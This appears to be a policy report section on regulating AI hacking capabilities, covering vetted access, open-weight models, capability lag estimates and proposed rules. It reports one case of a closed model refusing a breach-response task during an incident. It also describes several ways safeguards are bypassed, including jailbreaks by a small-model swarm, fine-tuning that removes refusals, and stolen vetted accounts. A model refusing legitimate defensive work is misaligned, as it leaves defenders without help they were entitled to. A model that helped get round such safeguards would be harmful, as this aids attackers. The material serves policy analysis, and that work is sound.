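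### The case for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should go further than unlocking existing models and train agents to attack.

1. Sophisticated attacks used to require scarce experts, so criminals saved them for valuable targets.
2. AI agents remove much of that cost. A criminal who can cheaply attack thousands of small targets makes a profit even if most attempts fail.
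3. Safeguards cannot prevent this, because attackers can use open-weight models, train their own, or divide an attack into steps that look harmless.
4. Defenders should therefore carry out such attacks first, in controlled settings, to learn which flaws criminals are likely to exploit.

The paper proposes that researchers build tests that cover every stage of an attack and train agents in cyber ranges, which are closed replicas of real networks where it is easy to measure whether an exploit works. It also proposes that they keep these agents inside audited ranges and release only defensive agents that have learned from them.

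The second step is well supported, since Britain's NCSC has already seen attacks become cheaper and faster. The third doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion, because safeguards that fail against a skilled group with its own model can still stop a criminal who depends on a commercial one. Zhuo and colleagues accept that safeguards may slow misuse for a time. Their argument shows that safeguards are not enough, but it doesn't justify weakening them.

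The fourth step has some merit. Todd reports that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws that Anthropic or Glasswing partners found. Since defenders cannot repair everything at once, an agent that identified the few dangerous flaws would save them a lot of work. But a working exploit is only partial evidence of danger, because attackers also consider which systems they can reach and what they would gain.

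Containment is the weakest part of the plan. The Hugging Face breach, five months after the paper appeared, showed that even one of the richest developers had failed to build a range that held its models. Zhuo and colleagues also admit that keeping such agents in the hands of responsible researchers would be hard, and they suggest access controls as a possible solution. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell attack capabilities to approved customers outside any official range, so the quality of the vetting matters more than they assumed.

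It is still useful for regulators to separate attack tools from repair tools. Most hospitals need a patch but not the exploit that led to it, so a law could give them easy access to defensive tools and reserve attack tools for professional testers.

### Should the law require identity checks?

The EU's code accepts vetted access as one possible safeguard, and the June executive order gives trusted partners early access to new models. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, sets out ways for governments to support access that favours defenders. A stricter law could allow developers to unlock high-risk dual-use work only for customers whose identity and authority they had verified. The identity check should not apply to benign work, because few people would accept having to show identification for tasks like debugging a website.

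Losing privacy is a serious drawback for security firms. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. The specialists' prompts can reveal unrepaired flaws in a client's network, so a developer's stored prompts would be valuable to thieves. The law could limit how long developers keep these records and which staff can read them, but keeping no records would make misuse much harder to investigate.

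Vetting also favours established organisations. Anthropic lets independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply for Defense Access, but that tier blocked 46 of the 50 simulated attacks. They cannot get Red Team Access without an organisation. A student with no record of reported flaws may struggle to get even the lowest tier.

Anthropic has said it wants partners overseas, but a Brazilian company that tests power grids would need a review involving American officials to get Specialized Access. After June's nationality ban, the company could reasonably worry about losing that access in a political dispute. A better rule would base access on applicants' work and authorisation, and let trusted foreign authorities vouch for them.

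Stolen accounts are probably the greatest security risk. An account with Red Team Access would be more useful to a criminal than most jailbreaks, because the developer has removed the relevant blocks. If each approved organisation had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Hardware keys and approved networks reduce the risk, but they do little against a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls an employee's computer. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring customers after approving them. For the most dangerous work, they could also ask for proof that the customer has permission to test the target.

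For now, AI companies decide who counts as a defender. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, argues that policy debates define defenders too narrowly, as people who monitor systems and respond to incidents, and overlook engineers who find flaws while writing software. An opinion article in CyberScoop points out that AI companies have an incentive to limit their own liability, which is not the same as protecting the public. They may turn away small applicants who bring little revenue and some risk. OpenAI also sells security tools, so a start-up with a competing product might have to ask its rival for access.

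A law could have a public body set the criteria for access and leave developers to check applicants against them. Developers would have to decide on each application within two weeks, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. If they all had to recognise the same credential, a small security firm could prove its identity once instead of applying separately to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

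## Open-weight models, which developers cannot guard after release

Vetting customers works only while the developer controls who can use its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the model's parameters, or weights. Critics of strict rules for closed models often argue that if attackers can download a capable model and run it without safeguards, making closed models safer mostly burdens honest users. The strength of this objection depends on how capable open models are, and they improved a great deal in 2026.

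### Why most safeguards do not survive release

A closed model's classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private machine without them. Refusal training is stored in the parameters, so it comes with the download, but anyone who can change the parameters can undo it. If the developer later finds a problem, it can publish a better version but cannot take back the old one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

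Open-weight models often have few safeguards for attackers to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers easily got past these refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards. Jailbreak resistance, which FAR.AI measures for closed models, is therefore a poor guide to how safe an open model is. Attackers may also study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

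*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, replies that closed models share their main weakness. In 2024, researchers used further training (fine-tuning) to remove safeguards from both Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data a customer submits, run classifiers on the altered model's answers, or stop offering fine-tuning, whereas an open-weight developer can do none of this after release.

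### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI uses two kinds of test to compare open and closed models. Short tasks measure single skills, such as reverse engineering, at levels from technical novice to expert. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In its July 2026 comparison, the main range was The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

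On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

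Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best closed models. In a test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

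Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defences. On one of them, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but their capabilities are clearly similar. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that the institute "did not need to jailbreak or modify" Kimi, which refused nothing, and that each successful attack cost about $42.

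The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at the upper end of UK AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Position relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | 5 months behind on short tasks, more than 7 on The Last Ones |
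| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 4 months behind on short tasks, nearly 7 on The Last Ones |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI (Barry) | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | Level with Claude Mythos 5, which came out about 5 months before Kimi's weights |

CAISI had estimated in May that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind, but that figure covers five subject areas, not just hacking.

In June, the Commerce Department issued an export control order barring foreigners from Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds. But about five months later, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attacks simulated networks about as well. Closed models have improved in the meantime. Both of OpenAI's Astra models have solved Zero Energy, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into.

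### How much time a rule for closed models buys

Suppose a law requires developers of closed models to block exploit writing from the day of release, and the safeguards hold. An attacker who wants the same help must wait for an equally capable open model. Open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, so the law would delay the attacker by about that long.

Any period in which the safeguards fail shortens the protection the rule provides. If an open equivalent is five months away and criminals use a universal jailbreak for the first two, the rule provides only three months of protection.

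UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can if open models lag by four months (2 to the power of 4/4.7), and 2.8 times as long if they lag by seven. The difference is probably larger just after a sudden advance like the one in April 2026. Because each new closed model starts another period of protection, a good rule can permanently keep attackers some months behind, though it does not keep any particular ability from them for long.

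These calculations assume that attackers switch to an open model as soon as a good enough one appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the costs and benefits of publishing weights, distinguishes the lag between releases from the time an attacker needs to switch and from the arrival of an actual attack. A small gang might need months to set up a new model, which would lengthen the protection. Withholding weights does not delay a state agency that has already jailbroken the closed model or stolen its weights.

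Low prices make the end of the period more serious. At the prices developers advertised in July, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three, but its price would suit the cheap mass attacks that Zhuo and colleagues warn about.

### An experiment on models and the systems around them

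Some researchers make a different objection, that a model's hacking ability depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a May 2026 paper since revised, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues ask whether regulators measure offensive AI correctly and whether restricting one model affects what they measure. They ran two experiments with LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

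In one experiment, five copies of the small model worked together to jailbreak GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, sharing what they learned over 15 rounds. They attacked each target 225 times to get instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and one of the researchers then read every answer it had counted as a success.

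| Share of attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| According to the AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| According to the human reader | 45.8% | 0% |

The AI judge had often counted Claude's organised refusals as help. A government agency that used the judge's scores and refused to buy any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would reject both models without learning that one was much safer. The large gap between the models is well supported, because two automated graders that applied a published scoring guide to every answer gave jailbreak rates of 5% to 12% for Claude and 43% to 44% for GPT-4o. The exact figure of zero is less certain, because it depends on one person's reading and the team kept no record of the individual decisions.

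In the other experiment, the team wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and gave it to the small model. With the full harness, which included pattern matching, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, the system found all nine in about four minutes. Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to two of the flawed lines but could not trigger any flaws.

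Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient, and that testers should report what the model and the harness each contribute. They would require whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to assess it, which here means the builder of the harness. They also want developers to present their own test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody with a better harness may get more out of it. This is especially important for open weights, because the developer can't respond when that happens.

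The proposed duty would apply to testers, companies that build on models, and buyers who rely on capability figures. Riegler and colleagues accept that criminals would ignore it. The duty would therefore not stop an attack, though it would give regulators better information.

The experiments do not show that a laptop model can replace a frontier one. Conventional security tools did nearly all the work in the second experiment, and the team had improved the harness over five versions by testing it on the same nine flaws. The team tested one artificial program, never attacked a network, and did not try a larger model. Both jailbreak targets were also out of date by mid-2026.

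The small model failed without its harness, which is some evidence for restricting powerful models, since an unskilled attacker would have got almost nothing from the small model alone. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker but reply that states and organised criminals can build their own harnesses. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign built one and still chose to run Claude in it.

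A study the paper cites gives better evidence that harnesses matter. In it, a program searched for good harnesses and, using a mid-sized open-weight model, found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. This took 192 graphics processors running for seven days, which a state or a rich criminal group could afford.

### What open models do for defenders

The strongest recent example of an open model helping defenders is the Hugging Face breach. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models, its preferred closed model, Anthropic's Opus, refused because of its cyber safeguards. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A company in the middle of a breach cannot wait several days for a developer to approve it as a defender.

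A hospital or bank can also run an open model without sending details of unpatched flaws in its systems to another company, and no supplier or foreign government can switch the model off. Research on how models work often requires access to the weights, as does some of UK AISI's safety research. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, cites tests by two security companies in which the open model GLM-5.2 did well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost.

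These benefits are a good reason not to ban open models, but they come mostly from models that already exist. Getting the newest model's weights six months sooner would help a hospital much less, especially if it can use the closed version through a vetted programme in the meantime. Most of the extra danger comes from the newest models, because defenders have not yet fixed the vulnerabilities those models can find.

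### How rules treat open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet the requirements of Article 55 whether or not they publish the parameters.

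The Act does much less to regulate people who alter an open model. Riegler and colleagues note that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 10^25. Undoing refusal training takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person who published a copy with that training undone would probably have no obligations as a provider.

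In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" of the model. A company that already sold a model through its own service would probably have to assess it again before publishing the weights. This is sensible because the earlier assessment may have relied on classifiers that downloaders will not have. The bill should require a new assessment in every such case, because publication always removes those protections.

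The British Commons committee that reported in November called for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. Refusal training alone cannot meet that demand for hacking. Developers would need to act before publication, by testing the model, delaying release of the weights or withholding them, for example.

The White House, by contrast, told leading AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Some headlines mentioned only Chinese models, but the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that American open models are exempt too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.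 Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that a breakthrough open model might still be reviewed later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg, says nearly the whole American technology industry opposed him. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face were among 25 signatories of a letter against early restrictions on open weights. Most of these companies sell chips, computing or services that benefit from free models, while Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with free ones.

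The practical argument for the exemption is that Moonshot will not delay a release because Washington asks, so testing only American open models could shift the market to Chinese ones. But testing under the framework is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, a small burden for an American developer. The exemption also leaves out the releases where testing beforehand matters most, because developers cannot guard an open model after release, whereas officials who find a problem in a closed model can still ask its developer to fix it.

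American policy on Chinese models has since focused on who uses them. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. The administration was considering requiring companies to disclose this use publicly (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). A bill moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). These measures could protect American companies from relying on a rival's technology, but criminals will not disclose which model they use.

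### What could reduce the risk

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that users have no dangerous knowledge to unlock. This is more promising for biological weapons than for hacking. Much of what an attacker needs is knowledge of how programs work and how they fail, which developers cannot remove without ruining the model for programmers. According to Riegler and colleagues, UK AISI has suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. Filtering could remove collections of ready-made malware, but attackers can give the model such material themselves.

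Testing a model before its developer publishes the weights is more practical. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot still had full control of the model. If the institutes had found that Kimi K3 could break into well-defended networks, they could have warned Moonshot and potential victims before the weights were published, although neither institute had the power to stop the release.

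A law could require this sequence. A developer whose model passed a certain level of hacking ability would have to offer it only as a hosted service for, say, 90 days before publishing the weights. During that time, officials would test it without safeguards, since many users will run it that way, and defenders would use it to find and fix flaws. The regulator could then allow publication or extend the wait. Open-weight developers would lose some of their appeal, but much less than under a ban. The law would not bind a Chinese company unless that company wanted access to the American or European market, or China adopted a similar rule.

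Companies that host open models can also apply safeguards. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many customers rent access to them from these companies. The hosts can use classifiers, keep records and close accounts, much as developers of closed models do, and a law could require these measures for models above the same level of hacking ability. But an attacker can rent bare processors and install the model, in which case the cloud company may see only that the machines are busy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests capping the computing power available to customers who do not prove what they are running. A cap might stop something like the 192-processor search for browser flaws, but it would do little against a single attack that costs $42. An attacker could also rent from a provider in a country without the rule.

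Governments could also try to lengthen the lag. The House report says that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and it recommends penalizing companies that do this illicitly. If that is right, developers that detect and block large-scale distillation would slow the development of open models that depend on it. The gain is uncertain because nobody has published a good estimate of how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

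Open models will probably keep catching up to closed ones, so any requirement that closed models block a particular ability should be temporary. Officials could test the best open models every three months and drop the requirement for whatever those models can already do reliably and cheaply. Defenders could then use the newest closed models for those tasks, and safeguards would focus on the abilities attackers cannot yet get by downloading an open model, which amount to a few months of progress.
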